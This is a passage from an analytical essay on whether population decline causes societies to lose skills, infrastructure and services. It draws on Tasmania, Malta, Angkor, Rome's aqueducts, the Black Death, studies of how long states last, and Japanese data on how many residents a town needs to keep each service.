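Islands partly avoid this problem because wide water limits contact. Rising seas separated Tasmania from mainland Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and its people were then isolated until Europeans arrived. The archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that their technology slowly declined throughout this time, and Henrich developed his model to explain why.

The best-documented loss is the bone point. Vaesen and colleagues write that Tasmanians made bone points before and soon after the separation, probably stopped about 4,000 years ago, and had none when Europeans arrived. They say this is the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Blinkhorn, Timbrell and colleagues (2026), in *Life on the edge*, also list fishing and the more complex stone tools as losses.

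Tasmanians also kept or took up many skills. Within the last 4,000 years they wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, mined and traded ochre, and made necklaces from pierced shells. They had many songs, dances and stories. Making a bone point required only breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Vaesen and colleagues argue that people who could build a canoe could surely still have made bone points, so they can't have stopped because it was too hard to learn.

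Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian case for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on one example. They added that critics should consider the whole set of techniques the points belonged to, since people may have lost a harder skill that required the points. In *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, a reply to Henrich, Dwight Read argues that the model's mathematics is sound but that one of its assumptions fails for hunter-gatherer toolkits.

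The dispute over fishing in Tasmania is about whether people forgot how to fish or decided to stop. Fish bones are common in older rubbish heaps on the north-west coast and disappear at roughly the same time as bone points. Early European visitors reported that Tasmanians refused offers of fish but ate plenty of shellfish. Refusing fish that someone else has caught suggests a taboo or a preference rather than a lack of skill. Seals and shellfish may also have provided more food for the effort. But a taboo could have developed after people had stopped fishing for some other reason, so the refusals don't settle why they stopped.

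The timing is a problem for the simplest version of Henrich's model. According to Vaesen, Henrich estimated that the population fell from 5,000 to 2,000. In the earlier example, a loss of 5 points in skill made nets useless. By the formula, a skill that 5,000 learners could just maintain would lose that much in less than six generations, or about 150 years, after the population fell to 2,000. But bone points survived for 6,000 to 8,000 years after the separation. The formula produces such a slow decline only if the number of learners stays within about 2 per cent of the critical number for some 240 generations or more, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

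A loss by chance fits the dates better, since it could happen thousands of years after the group became isolated. A change in diet or clothing also fits the dates.

A few thousand people lived in Tasmania with almost no outside contact for about 10,000 years. Whatever the reason they gave up bone points and fishing, they kept their boats, shelters and baskets, so Tasmania is not an example of collapse. It at least shows that a small, isolated population can keep some fairly demanding skills for a very long time.

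### Malta

Malta is much smaller, and the people there may have survived only because they weren't isolated. Archaeologists have found that hunter-gatherers used the island for at least a thousand years, between about 8,500 and 7,500 years ago. By then it had been separate from Sicily for more than 5,000 years, and reaching it meant crossing at least 80 kilometres of open sea.

Blinkhorn and colleagues estimated how many people Malta could feed. They calculated plant growth from past rainfall and temperature, then used records of 305 recent hunter-gatherer populations to convert plant growth into people per square kilometre. Their highest estimates for the period they studied are 144 to 170 people, and the estimates based on groups in similarly dry places are 90 to 106. A group of that size might last up to five generations. For long-term survival, they cite a minimum of 1,000 people who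 contribute to the next generation, which requires a considerably larger total population. They conclude that people must have kept crossing the sea, perhaps to visit for a season or to settle for a while and leave again.

The study takes the minimum of 1,000 from genetics and infers the voyages from it, so the voyages can't serve as evidence for that figure. Other evidence is consistent with small numbers or short stays, though. Deer survived on Malta throughout the period, which would be surprising if a permanent population had been hunting them for a thousand years. Eating more seafood could have supported a larger population, but fish and sea mammals make up only a tiny share of the animal remains at the site.

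Malta also suggests how a gradual loss of skill could turn into a tipping point. Blinkhorn and colleagues note that seafaring is among the most complex hunter-gatherer skills, and that a small group is at greater risk of losing it. If the islanders forgot how to build a seagoing boat, they would lose contact with Sicily, and their connected population would drop from thousands to about 150. They would then be more likely to lose other skills, and would have no visitors to teach them boatbuilding again. The critical population in this case would be the number of people needed to keep building and sailing boats, which might be far smaller than the number needed to maintain everything else.

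### From toolkits to power grids

A modern town resembles Malta more than Tasmania, because it gets its transformers and most of its know-how from elsewhere. Henrich and colleagues say that counting tools is a poor way to compare modern places, because products are traded worldwide. They instead cite the number of patents a city produces, which its population strongly predicts. But patents measure invention, and a shrinking town mostly needs to maintain things that others invented.

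The Oceanian slope also doesn't imply that half the people could keep four-fifths of a grid running. The field comparisons measure how many separate techniques a society has, and most fishing tools work independently, so an islander who has forgotten how to make a fish trap can still use a hook. A grid's parts depend on each other, so a grid that has lost a fifth of its types of component, including its circuit breakers, can't safely run at all.

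The laboratory results may apply better to how utilities train their staff. Muthukrishna's learners did better with five people to learn from than with one. A small water plant may have only one experienced operator, whether the town has 2,000 residents or 4,000, and when that operator retires, the successor has learned from one person and has nobody to ask. Even if the town doesn't grow, the plant can avoid this by sending its trainees to work at several larger plants.

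## Historical collapses of cities and states

In some past societies, whole cities emptied, and their canals, aqueducts and governments stopped working. The population usually fell in these cases, but it is often hard to tell whether people's departure caused the infrastructure to fail or was a result of the failure.

### Tainter and Diamond on collapse

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter set out the best-known general theory of collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, soldiers, specialists and rules. Farmers have to feed all these people. The first additions bring large benefits because societies usually start with the easiest and most useful ones, but later additions take as many resources or more and achieve less.

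Suppose every 1,000 officials consume 2,000 tonnes of grain a year. The first 1,000 organise irrigation and add 10,000 tonnes to the harvest, the next 1,000 add 4,000, and a third 1,000 add only 1,000. The society is still better off than it would be with no officials, but the last group consumes twice what it adds. This leaves less grain to spare, so the society may not survive a drought or an invasion that it would once have withstood. Tainter thought many people might then prefer to let the state collapse, and he noted that some inhabitants of the western Roman Empire welcomed the invaders.

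Losing people makes this worse if the number of officials stays the same. Supporting the 3,000 officials takes 6,000 tonnes, or 60 kilograms from each of 100,000 farmers. If an epidemic kills a quarter of the farmers, the rest have to give 80 kilograms each. Tainter saw something like this in Rome, where the army and the bureaucracy grew after epidemics had reduced the number of taxpayers. In his theory, the danger is in losing taxpayers faster than officials. This doesn't imply a critical population size, because a small society with few officials could do well.

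Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) defines collapse as a drastic and lasting fall, over a large area, in population or in political, economic or social complexity. By this definition, a large enough loss of people is a collapse even if everything else keeps working, so the definition doesn't help determine whether depopulation causes collapse. Most of Diamond's cases also begin with more people than the land could support.

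One of his cases does involve a very small population, the few dozen Polynesians who lived on Henderson Island in the Pacific. The island has no good stone for tools, so they imported stone from other islands. When the trade ended, around 1500, they made do with tools of shell and bone. The island was empty when Europeans reached it in 1606. As on Malta, contact with other islands had probably made such a small settlement possible.

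### Two models of diminishing returns

Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, turned Tainter's argument into a simulation. It has 400 members, all of them labourers at first, with random links between them. At each step, the model draws a number *R* for how good conditions are, usually a little below 1. Total output is

*R* × (uncoordinated labourers + coordinated labourers^1.05)

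A labourer is coordinated if linked to at least one administrator. The exponent makes coordinated labourers more productive, but administrators produce nothing. Whenever output falls below 1 per member, the society appoints one more administrator.

Suppose that every remaining labourer is coordinated, which is the best case. The formula then gives the following results:

| Administrators | Output per member in a perfect year | Share of steps with a shortage |
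|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.28 | 3% |
| 40 | 1.21 | 6% |
| 60 | 1.14 | 14% |
| 80 | 1.07 | 38% |
| 100 | just under 1 | 100% |

The society responds to each shortage by appointing another administrator, which makes the next shortage more likely. The tipping point comes at 100 administrators, when the society can't meet its needs even in a perfect year and so appoints another at every step. After 300 more steps, nobody is left to work and output is zero. The collapse takes much less time than the period before it.

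Schunck and colleagues found that the society can avoid this if an average of at least one member per step also switches roles at random. When nearly everyone is an administrator, random switching returns at least as many administrators to work as the society appoints. But with frequent switching, slightly more than half the members end up as administrators, and the society produces only about half of what it needs. It counts as surviving because nobody in the model can starve. The society never dismisses administrators on purpose. Schunck and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that Tainter found little evidence of societies choosing to simplify. Byzantium may have been an exception.

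This model fixes the population at 400, so population is neither a cause nor a consequence. Its size has only a small effect, as repeating the calculation for 200 members lowers the tipping point from 25 per cent administrators to about 22.

In the other model, a society declines because a resource runs out. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) describes a society as a chain of stocks measured in energy. The economy grows by using up natural resources, part of it turns into bureaucracy, and everything ends up as pollution. Production depends on both the economy and the remaining resources. With only resources and an economy, production rises and falls at the same speed. Adding bureaucracy and pollution usually makes the decline faster than the growth, because the bureaucracy keeps draining the economy while the resources run out.

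The model's decline is smooth, though, and "faster than growth" is a weak test of collapse. The model does show hysteresis, since halving the bureaucracy during the decline doesn't restore the earlier level of production, but this happens because the resource is gone. A society that used a renewable resource slowly would not have this problem, however many officials it had. So the curve resembles Tainter's but has a different cause. Bardi and colleagues find similar loops in data on the Roman army and American whaling, but many industries that boom and then run short of something would produce them.

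Bardi and colleagues include population in the economy instead of modeling it separately, so people and production decline together by assumption, and the model can't show which declines first.

### Angkor's canals

Angkor, in present-day Cambodia, was the capital of the Khmer kingdom and covered about 1,000 square kilometres by the thirteenth century. Over about 600 years, its people built a huge system of canals, embankments, moats and reservoirs to control floods and water their fields. The court moved away in the fifteenth century, and the population fell steeply, although some people always remained.

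Penny, Zachreson and colleagues (2018), in *The demise of Angkor*, converted archaeological maps into a network of 1,013 channels and banks and 617 junctions, and simulated floods in it to see how the system might have failed. If a canal splits into two equal branches and a flood scours one of them, the deeper branch then takes more than half of the water. The water in the other branch slows down and drops its silt, so that branch becomes shallower and takes even less. Every canal downstream of the silted branch also gets less water, so the damage spreads.

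Small floods did little harm in the simulation, but above a critical flood size, the damage increased abruptly and cascaded through the network. This happened under a much wider range of soil conditions when the flow was about six times normal than when it was double. The damage was worst where the network took its water from the rivers, and lessened downstream where branches rejoined. The real damage fits this pattern quite well. In the fourteenth century, as decades of drought gave way to unusually wet years, the Siem Reap canal cut as much as 8 metres into the ground and seems to have captured most of a river's flow.

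The threshold here is a flood size, and Angkor's population does not affect it because the simulation leaves out repairs. A city with enough labour could have dammed the deep channel and dug out the silted one. There was probably time to make these repairs, since tree rings suggest that damaging floods came more than ten years apart.

In *Geoarchaeological evidence from Angkor* (2019), Penny, Hall and colleagues examined mud from the moat of Angkor Thom, the walled citadel at the centre of the city. Pollen, charcoal and washed-in soil showed that people used the surrounding land less and less from about 1316. By the end of the 14th century, plants had overgrown the moat. The researchers suggest that the canals may have failed, or gone unrepaired, because the ruling elite had already left.

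The canal's deep cut most likely dates from around 1350, but the radiocarbon range runs from about 1268 to 1440, so the cut could have come before or after the decline began. The mud also comes from one spot in the administrative centre, and farmers further out may have stayed. At Koh Ker, which was briefly the Khmer capital in the tenth century, Hall, Penny and Hamilton (2018) found that people kept using the land for several centuries after the court left.

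If the elite did leave first, Angkor could have lost its canals while it still had plenty of residents. Repairing a city-wide network requires someone to plan the work and to call up and feed thousands of labourers. The effective population would be the people who could still be organised for repairs, and that number could fall quickly when the court moved away. The canals could then have failed within a few flood seasons, even though the city had been declining for decades.

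### Rome's aqueducts

Rome may have had a million people in the second century, and it eventually had eleven aqueducts. Frontinus, who took charge of the water supply in 97 AD, described nine of them, totalling about 420 kilometres. His permanent staff of 700, mostly slaves, included overseers, masons and plasterers.

Rome's population fell by perhaps nine-tenths over the next four centuries. Much of the decline came in the fifth century, when invaders sacked the city twice and the Vandals seized North Africa, which had supplied much of its grain. Yet at least some of the aqueducts were still running in the early sixth century. Theoderic, the Gothic king who then ruled Italy from Ravenna, appointed a count of the aqueducts to look after them. Officials complained in letters about trees growing in the masonry, thieves taking the lead and bronze, and people diverting the water to mills and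 gardens.

Rome's aqueducts kept running, in poor repair, after the city had lost most of its people, because a government with revenue from the rest of Italy paid for them. The water stopped in 537, when another Gothic army besieged the city and cut the aqueducts. The Roman general Belisarius blocked the openings to keep enemy soldiers from crawling in. He replaced the city's flour mills, which had run on aqueduct water, with mills on boats in the Tiber. The great baths closed for good, and people drew water from wells and the river.

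By the late eighth century, Rome had perhaps a few tens of thousands of people, and the papacy governed it. Pope Hadrian I repaired four aqueducts, and for one of them he brought in a large workforce from the countryside to the south. He had money, authority and people nearby whom he could call on, though he didn't have Frontinus's staff.

A rough calculation suggests how much of its aqueduct system Rome could have maintained alone. Frontinus had 700 workers for a million people, or one for every 600 metres of aqueduct. At the same ratios, a city of 50,000 would have 35 workers, enough for 21 kilometres. That is the length of the Aqua Virgo, one of the shorter aqueducts, which runs mostly underground and supplied at least some water through most of the Middle Ages. Fifty thousand people didn't need eleven aqueducts, so the decline looks like scaling back, though a war took place during it.

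The losses were also reversible, though recovery took a long time. The popes fully restored the Virgo aqueduct in 1570. By 1612, when the city had only about 100,000 people, they had built two more, partly from ancient remains.

### Europe after the Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed roughly a third to a half of the population within about four years. England's population fell from nearly 5 million to about 2.6 million. Further outbreaks followed, and a century later the population was only about 2 million.

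This case has the clearest order of events. The deaths came first and were sudden, with an outside cause, so failing infrastructure cannot have caused the initial population loss. The deaths also left buildings, tools and fields undamaged.

The Black Death severely disrupted England at first. In January 1349, the Bishop of Bath and Wells told the dying that if they couldn't find a priest, they could confess to a layman, or even to a woman. Edward III called off a parliament, and the next one didn't meet until 1351. But manor courts kept meeting and recorded who had died and who had inherited the land, and the government still functioned well enough to pass laws to hold down wages. Those laws didn't work for long. Over the following century, the real wages of English labourers roughly doubled, since there was more land for each survivor.

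The main crafts survived too. Florence had around 100,000 people before the plague and about 40,000 in the 1420s, when Filippo Brunelleschi was building the world's largest masonry dome on its cathedral. By Henrich's formula, if a craft had only just enough learners to maintain its skill, halving their number would lower that skill by 0.7 points per generation. Over 150 years, or six generations, the loss would be about 4 points, close to the loss that made nets useless in the earlier example. Europe's major crafts show no such general decline, probably because they had far more learners than they needed or because masters moved to where they were wanted.

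Crafts with few practitioners in small towns were more at risk. If half of all people die at random, a town with three bell-founders has a one in eight chance of losing all of them, compared with about one in a thousand for a town with ten. Some large projects also ended. Siena stopped work on what would have been one of the largest cathedrals in Europe when the plague came in 1348, and never finished it.

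Few of the many villages that disappeared did so during the plague itself. Most emptied over the next century and a half, as tenants left poor land for better farms or landlords turned fields into sheep pasture. A village where families shared plough teams and a mill might well have had a critical size. If so, hundreds of villages fell below that size at different times, causing a slow decline but not the collapse of any kingdom.

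Europe still had tens of millions of people after the Black Death, and medieval infrastructure was simple. A watermill needed a miller, a carpenter and a smith, and most districts had all three. The Black Death shows that losing half the population in a few years doesn't by itself destroy such a society, but it is weaker evidence about a society whose water plants need imported parts and licensed operators.

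### How states end

Larger comparisons cover hundreds of states, but they examine how the risk of a state ending changes with its age rather than its population size. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found that the risk rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. The sample was 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, and the pattern was similar in Europe, the Americas and China. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports much the same result from a second database, with 291 entries. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that the risk was the same at every age.

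The risk rises with age even though the usual bias makes it appear to fall: if some states are fragile from the start, they end early and leave the sturdier ones behind. This might explain why the risk levels off after 200 years. But short-lived states are also less likely to leave records. If many that lasted only ten or twenty years are missing from the databases, young states will look safer than they were.

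The results provide little evidence about infrastructure, because a state can end while everything else continues. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes an expanded version of the main database, with more than 440 states over about 5,000 years. The expanded version gives rough start and end dates and doesn't yet separate full collapses from changes of government. A coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another counts as an ending, as does the change from the Roman Republic to the Empire, though the water supply would have kept working in both cases.

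The results also do not identify the cause of the rising risk. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few people. In some models, population growth raises the risk. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates states that collapse from within when the population fills all the positions available to the elite. This ended about 30 per cent of the simulated states, and neighbours annexed the rest. States that started with few people lasted around 500 years, while those that formed after a collapse, with more people, lasted about 200. A model by Lawson and Oak (2014) produces sudden collapse from political inequality alone, and its states are least stable when their leaders are most powerful.

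Luke Kemp develops the argument about inequality in *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025), a book based on the larger database, and blames the breakdown of societies on oligarchies that get out of control. Kirkus Reviews reports that he finds collapse is often gradual and just as often cataclysmic. An Italian peasant might not have noticed the fall of the Roman Empire, and some people were better off without the state that had taxed them. The harm from failing infrastructure depends on how much people rely on the state to provide it. A peasant with a well lost little when an aqueduct failed, but few people in a modern city have a well.

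### Slow transformations and dramatic endings

Many historians think that "collapse" is the wrong word for most of these events. Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) helped persuade a generation of scholars that the Roman world had gradually transformed, with its religion, law and learning largely intact. *Questioning Collapse* (2010), a collection of essays responding to Diamond, makes similar arguments about other societies. Maya kings disappeared from many lowland cities in the ninth century, but millions of Maya people live in the region today. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* cautions that breaks in the archaeological record may often reflect social change rather than a collapse in population.

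*From village to state, and back again* describes how Sri Lanka repeatedly lost and rebuilt cities after the decline of Anuradhapura, its capital for nearly 1,500 years.

Bryan Ward-Perkins disagreed about Rome in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005). He found that ordinary goods such as pots, roof tiles and coins became much scarcer and cruder in much of the west. The decline was most extreme in Britain, where the large potteries shut down within a few decades of the end of Roman rule around 410, and potters across most of the lowlands gave up the wheel for generations. Ward-Perkins thought the Roman economy's sophistication had made the fall worse, because people who had always bought pots from distant specialists no longer knew how to make good ones when the trade stopped.

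Both sides may be right about different things, because a pottery industry needs a supply chain in a way that a language or a religion doesn't. Britain is perhaps the closest historical match to Stross's fear about specialists who depend on one another. Its population probably fell, but the potteries seem to have closed too quickly for a shortage of people to be the main cause. The potteries lost their connected population when the army, coinage and markets disappeared.

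In nearly every case, several possible causes occurred together. Within about ten years of the siege of 537, Rome suffered two more sieges, an epidemic of plague and some of the coldest summers in two thousand years. Angkor had droughts, floods, hostile neighbours and a growing coastal trade that drew the court away. Adding more cases helps distinguish the causes only if they sometimes occur separately, and few cases come as close to that as the Black Death.

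The surviving evidence is also biased towards dramatic endings. The historian Procopius wrote that only 500 ordinary people were left in Rome when it fell to the Goths in 546, and writers have repeated the figure ever since. No one kept a similar record of when a channel stayed blocked because the last man who cleared it had died. Databases have the same bias. Kemp left out 30 cases, including the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), because it was unclear whether they were states or when they had begun and ended. A society that faded over two centuries is more likely to be missing because its end is hard to date.

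## Shops, clinics and schools in shrinking towns

Japan's slow population decline is much better documented than that of any ancient city. Its population peaked at about 128 million in 2008 and has fallen since, and its business censuses count the hospitals, banks and barbers in every municipality. Researchers have used these counts to estimate how many people a place needs before it has each service.

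### Customers within reach

These estimates are based on central place theory, which the German geographer Walter Christaller proposed in 1933 to explain the sizes and spacing of towns. Like the water company in the earlier example, a shop needs a minimum number of customers to cover its fixed costs. Geographers call this number the threshold of the service, and the distance that customers will travel is its range. A shop can survive only if enough people live within range.

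Suppose a chemist needs 3,000 people, and customers will travel 5 kilometres. A circle with that radius covers about 79 square kilometres. At 50 people per square kilometre, it holds about 3,900 people, and the chemist stays open. At 35, it holds about 2,700, and the chemist closes. But if a new road makes people willing to travel 10 kilometres, the circle holds about 11,000 people even at the lower density. People may also use the road to shop in a larger town, so a village shop can close even though no one has moved away.

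Everyone buys bread, but few people need a lawyer in a given year, so lawyers need more people around them than bakers do. The theory therefore predicts that a town with a rare service will also have the more common ones. Mori and Ogawa (2025) tested this on 431 Japanese cities in *Sustainability of Cities under Population Decline*. For each pair of industries, they calculated what share of the cities with the rarer one also had the more common one. The average was 77 per cent for 1,858 detailed kinds of business and 94 per cent for 322 broader kinds of service, both far higher than if the businesses had been scattered at random. If shrinking towns lose their rarest services first, cinemas should usually close before hospitals, and hospitals before banks.

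### Measuring the threshold for each service

Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) publishes a measure that it calls the existence probability. It sorts municipalities into narrow bands by population, such as 2,000 to 2,400 people, and calculates the share in each band that have at least one hospital, bank or other service. It then finds the smallest band in which this share exceeds 50 per cent, and the smallest in which it exceeds 80 per cent. MLIT's *National Land Management and Maintenance*, a set of slides, gives the midpoints of these bands, using mostly 2014 data:

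| Service | Population at which half of municipalities have it | Population at which four fifths have it |
|---|---|---|
| Barber | 600 | 1,400 |
| Dental clinic | 1,800 | 2,600 |
| Convenience store | 2,200 | 3,800 |
| Private tutoring school | 4,500 | 8,500 |
| Bank | 6,500 | 9,500 |
| Hospital | 17,500 | 22,500 |
| Hamburger restaurant | 27,500 | 47,500 |
| University | 97,500 | 225,000 |
| Cinema | 175,000 | 275,000 |

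These figures are less precise than they look. MLIT's *White Paper on Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism in Japan 2015* (2015) put the 50 per cent mark for general hospitals outside the three big metropolitan areas at 5,500 people. The later slides put the mark for hospitals in the same part of the country at 17,500, although the number of hospitals had hardly changed. Hospitals are very unlikely to have suddenly needed three times as many people.

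Kuzawa, Harada and Sagae (2022), in *Estimation of existence probabilities based on logistic models for service industries and its applications*, explain how such jumps can happen. The share of places with a service often goes up and down as population increases, and MLIT's rule picks the first population band where the share is above the threshold. The share with a museum crosses 80 per cent at 35,000 people, but then drops back and crosses again at 50,000, 60,000, 75,000 and 90,000. Kuzawa and colleagues replaced these fluctuations with a smooth S-shaped curve, which puts the 80 per cent mark for museums at about 115,000.

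Their curves also show how widely the services overlap. This table gives the share of places that have each service, rounded down to the nearest 10 per cent:

| Population | Dental clinic | Coffee shop | Bank | Kindergarten | Hospital | Karaoke centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 60% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
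| 2,000 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

There is no population at which most of these services vanish together. The curves probably overstate how many of the smallest places have them, because this type of curve can't fall quickly to zero. A smooth curve also can't show a sudden step, but the raw bands suggest that towns with and without a bank overlap widely in size, since a fifth of towns with 9,500 people have no bank and half of those with 6,500 have one. Each town might still lose its bank at a definite size that depends on its wealth and its neighbours.

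A service can also reach a town that has no establishment of its own. On the fitted curve, a municipality needs about 200,000 people for an 80 per cent chance of having a waterworks establishment, yet about 98 per cent of people in Japan have piped water. MLIT's measure is therefore more useful for services such as barbers than for networks such as water supply.

In a trial calculation, MLIT found that automation would lower the thresholds only a little. It multiplied labour's share of costs by the share of jobs that machines could take over to estimate how many fewer customers each business would need. The 50 per cent mark falls from 2,200 people to 1,950 for a convenience store, but only from 7,500 to about 7,430 for a home-care service.

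### From several barbers to none

The existence probability does not distinguish a town with one barber from a town with ten. Harada, Kuzawa and Sagae (2023), in *Study on the estimation of the number of service facilities*, therefore used data from 1,891 municipalities and city wards to estimate how many establishments a place of a given size normally has. A place with 1,000 people typically has more than one barber and more than one nursery, while a hamburger restaurant needs about 30,000 people.

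The fit is good for most industries, partly because Harada and colleagues kept only the 59 of 301 industries whose numbers already tracked population closely. Local tastes also matter. For example, grilled-meat restaurants are more common than expected in much of western Japan and in some districts known for their beef.

These results suggest that many services shrink gradually for a long time before a town reaches a threshold. A town with eight barbers that loses half its people might lose four barbers, and residents would mostly notice a longer wait. Losing the last barber is a much bigger change, because everybody then has to travel for a haircut.

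Thresholds can apply to districts as well as whole towns. *Minimum Maintainable Population in Core Areas* (2023), a civil engineering study, covered the local centres where medium-sized Japanese cities have chosen to concentrate services. It estimated the minimum population and density at which each centre could keep the services it needs, and found that some centres fall short. A city of 300,000 could therefore lose services in one district while keeping them elsewhere.

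### Japan's cities in 2120

Mori and Ogawa looked for the population at which a city can keep all of five essential services: obstetrics, funerals, laundry, supermarkets and convenience stores. The population that best separated cities with all five from the others was between about 20,000 and 30,000. This threshold depends heavily on including obstetrics, because only 283 of the 431 cities had an obstetrics department, while at least 413 had each of the other services.

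Even the strictest version of the threshold does not cleanly separate cities with all five services from those without. Only 183 cities were above it, but 266 had all five services, so at least 83 smaller cities had them too. Mori and Ogawa call cities below the range unsustainable and at risk of disappearing, which seems too strong for a place whose residents can give birth in the next town.

*Sustainability of cities under declining population and decreasing distance frictions* (Mori and Murakami, 2025) identifies the 431 cities by dividing Japan into squares of about one kilometre. It counts a cluster of adjoining squares as a city if each square has at least 1,000 people and the cluster has at least 10,000 in total. In 2020 these cities held 80 per cent of the population on 6 per cent of the land. The minimum of 10,000 only determines which places are counted, and a town does not change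 in any particular way when its population falls to 9,900.

Mori and Murakami project that the number of cities in each size class will fall by more than a third in 50 years and by more than half in 100. They use the official population forecast and assume that the share of people living in cities will rise to 90 per cent by 2120 and that large cities will keep gaining relative to small ones, as they have since 1970. In their theory, faster trains and better roads make neighbouring cities compete, and those with small home markets lose.

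Mori and Ogawa used an earlier version of the projection, which has 307 cities left in 2070 and 228 in 2120. A town that no longer counts as a city may still have a supermarket, a dentist and several thousand people, so these numbers describe a long decline and don't show that towns will collapse.

### Clinics that close when the doctor retires

Japan's health ministry expects many places to lose their last clinic by 2040. According to *One in Five Japanese Municipalities Predicted to Have No Clinics by 2040*, 77 municipalities had no clinic in 2022. If every doctor retired at 75 and nobody took over, the number would reach 342 by 2040, or 18 per cent of all municipalities. If doctors worked until 80, it would be 244.

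This forecast of clinic closures does not take the number of patients into account. Many clinics have only one doctor, and 53 per cent of clinic doctors were 60 or older in 2022. If doctors worked five years longer, 98 municipalities that would otherwise have no clinic would still have at least one, with no change in population. The forecast probably overstates the losses, because it assumes that no young doctors will replace those who retire. Even so, a town with enough patients can lose its clinic when its only doctor retires, just as a water plant can lose its last operator.

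A similar shortage may affect other services. MLIT estimates that in 2045, shops, care homes, bus companies and other everyday services will need about 10 per cent fewer workers than in 2015, but about 25 per cent fewer will be available. At 2015 staffing levels, this would leave about a sixth of the jobs unfilled. Some businesses would then close even though they still had enough customers.

*Future Possible Changes in Medically Underserved Areas in Japan* (2024) simulates closures caused by a lack of patients, assuming that a clinic or hospital closes once fewer than 1,000 people live within 4 kilometres. By 2050, about 1,600 of Japan's 96,296 clinics and hospitals would close, fewer than 2 per cent. The land more than 4 kilometres from the nearest clinic or hospital would grow by 31 per cent, but the number of people living there would fall from about 964,000 to 763,000, because those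 areas are also losing population.

The limit of 1,000 people comes from a government rule on where to open rural public clinics, and the study acknowledges that real clinics may stay open below it. About 70 per cent of the simulated closures happen before 2030, probably because many clinics already had fewer than 1,000 people nearby in 2020. If so, those clinics were surviving below the supposed threshold.

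### How many residents does a school need?

A school needs children, who may be a small and shrinking share of a town's population. Under Japanese rules, a primary school can normally combine two neighbouring year groups into one class if they have 16 or fewer pupils in total. To keep the years separate, it needs a little over eight children per year. An ageing town with four births a year per 1,000 residents needs more than 2,000 people to have that many children. In 1973, when Japan had about 19 births per 1,000 people, a town would have needed little more than 400.

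The minimum has risen about fivefold in this example, although the school and the rule are the same. A school can scale back for a while by combining classes, but if pupil numbers keep falling, the local authority may merge it with another. Japan closed about 8,600 public schools between 2002 and 2020. Teaching can continue after a merger, but some children then face a long bus journey, so a thinly populated district may keep a tiny school that a suburb would close.

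### Do closures drive people away?

MLIT describes a vicious cycle in which shops, bus routes and schools close, the town becomes less attractive, and more people leave, though it says this won't happen everywhere. In a 2015 government survey reported in MLIT's *Simulation Analysis of the Availability of Everyday Services*, 65 per cent of respondents named good medical and care facilities as important when choosing a home, and 62 per cent named convenient shopping.

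*Relationships between population indicators and urban and housing factors* (Tada and Toma, 2022) compared Japanese municipalities that contain densely populated districts. Where more people lived within walking distance of clinics and shops, population change and net migration tended to be more favourable. But shops also open where people are arriving, so the pattern doesn't show that closures cause departures. A better test would compare towns whose only doctor happened to reach retirement age with similar towns whose doctor was younger.

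Job losses give a rough estimate of the feedback between service closures and population decline. In rural Japan, about two thirds of jobs are in services. Suppose about half of all residents work, so that each job supports two people, and every service job depends on local customers. If 100 people leave, about 34 service jobs disappear, and if each of those workers leaves with one other person, about 67 more people go. Each round of departures is then about 0.67 times the size of the last (the loop gain), so the original 100 departures eventually become about 300.

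This is a large effect, but it dies out. It probably overestimates the effect through jobs, since some services sell to outsiders and some workers find other jobs or retire. Inconvenience could cause more departures, for instance if families moved after a school closed. The gain would exceed 1 only if each round of 100 departures caused at least another 33 people to leave for reasons other than jobs. That might happen in a small town that lost its school and its only clinic in the same few years.

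### Small towns and shrunken towns

All the thresholds so far come from comparing places of different sizes at about the same time. Kuzawa and colleagues used their curves to predict what will happen to towns in Ishikawa prefecture, assuming that a town that shrinks will be like one that is already small. Suzu, for example, had 14,625 people in 2015 and may have 6,112 in 2045. On their curve, its chance of having a coffee shop would fall from 90 to 70 per cent. In the worst-hit town in the prefecture, the average predicted fall across 272 industries is about 26 per cent.

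One reason to doubt the assumption is that opening a shop takes more customers than keeping one open. Suppose a chemist's shop costs 30 million yen a year to run, plus 10 million a year to repay the loan for fitting it out, and earns 10 million yen for every 1,000 residents. Nobody will open one in a town with fewer than 4,000 people, but an existing shop that has repaid its loan can stay open until the population drops below 3,000. If it closes then, it won't reopen until the town has grown back to 4,000, which is an example of hysteresis. This could explain some of the overlap in the data, because two towns with 3,500 people may have different services if one used to be larger.

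This suggests that shrinking towns keep their shops longer than the tables predict. But their residents are often older, so shopkeepers may retire without successors, and schools run short of children sooner.

Thresholds can also change over time. Mori and Ogawa found that their range stayed at roughly 20,000 to 30,000 people in 2010, 2015 and 2020, but Japan's population fell by less than 2 per cent in those years, so this was a weak test of whether it would change. Care for older people changed much more. The number of day-care and short-stay centres in MLIT's figures rose from 12,983 to 31,713 between the two versions of its table, so many towns gained a service while losing people. The number of districts officially without a doctor fell from 2,920 in 1966 to 557 in 2022, thanks to better transport and efforts to send doctors there. Some of that fall may instead reflect depopulation,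 because districts with fewer than 50 residents are not counted.

The comparisons are therefore a better guide to the order in which a town will lose its services than to the population at which it loses each one. A town that shrinks from 30,000 people to 2,000 will probably lose its hospital before its last dentist, but it could lose its bank before or after either. Each loss may be sudden for the people who used the service, but the losses will usually be spread over decades.

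## Pipes, roads and budgets in shrinking towns

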